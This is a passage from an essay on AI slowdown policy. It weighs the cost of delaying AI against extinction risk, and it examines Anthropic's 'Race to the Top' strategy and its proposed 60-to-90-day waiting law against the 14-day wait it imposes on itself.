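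The benefits of AI are a serious reason for haste. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose a year's delay would cause 30 million deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. Evan Hubinger puts that chance at 10% or more. At 10%, a year of safety research would have to remove only about one twenty-fifth of the danger. People who think the danger is tiny, or that another year of research would achieve nothing, should reject the delay. But someone who agrees with Amodei that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk can't easily cite the cures as a reason not to delay.

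Others oppose any slowdown. On the day of the accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to matter more than the Industrial Revolution. Amodei acknowledges that his warnings have led people to accuse him of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture the regulators. A leading company gains if everyone has to stop where they are, which is a good reason to let somebody else write the rules. It is a weaker reason to reject the rules Amodei proposes, because they would restrict Anthropic as much as any other company.

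### How urgency works both ways

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say that AI should increase people's power and leave them in control of the future. They call this belief "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. Amodei likewise writes that we must not let authoritarian states reach superintelligence first and that we must slow down.

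The same belief can consistently support both racing ahead and slowing down. If a short period will settle the future, it matters who is in front when it comes and how carefully they proceed. Someone who expected AI to develop gradually over a century, with plenty of chances to correct mistakes, would have little reason to race or to call for emergency limits on its pace. But the belief gives hardly any guidance on how much to race and how much to slow down, so a company can speed up one month, slow down the next, and explain both decisions by it.

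Amodei hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's safety practices win it employees and customers, and rivals copy those practices to compete. He writes that this works best if Anthropic leads, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing others into both. He considers its safety standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks they don't justify the acceleration. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example, though with less effect.

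The belief that only one's own group can be trusted persists here. A commenter who defended Anthropic on StanislavKrym's post supposed that the company expected an 80% chance of a good outcome if it built the AI, and 60% if anyone else did. Under those assumptions, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But the argument depends entirely on the 20-point gap, which Anthropic would have to estimate by comparing itself with its competitors.

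Anthropic asks for a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days, but it now makes itself wait only 14. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down, but only if its rivals did too, would behave this way, as a state would in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. A company that wanted credit for caution while giving up little would also behave this way.

A real bill would make it possible to tell the two apart, and one may come soon. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington as the balance of power there is about to shift. The new Congress meets in January, when Anthropic plans to begin its delayed training run.
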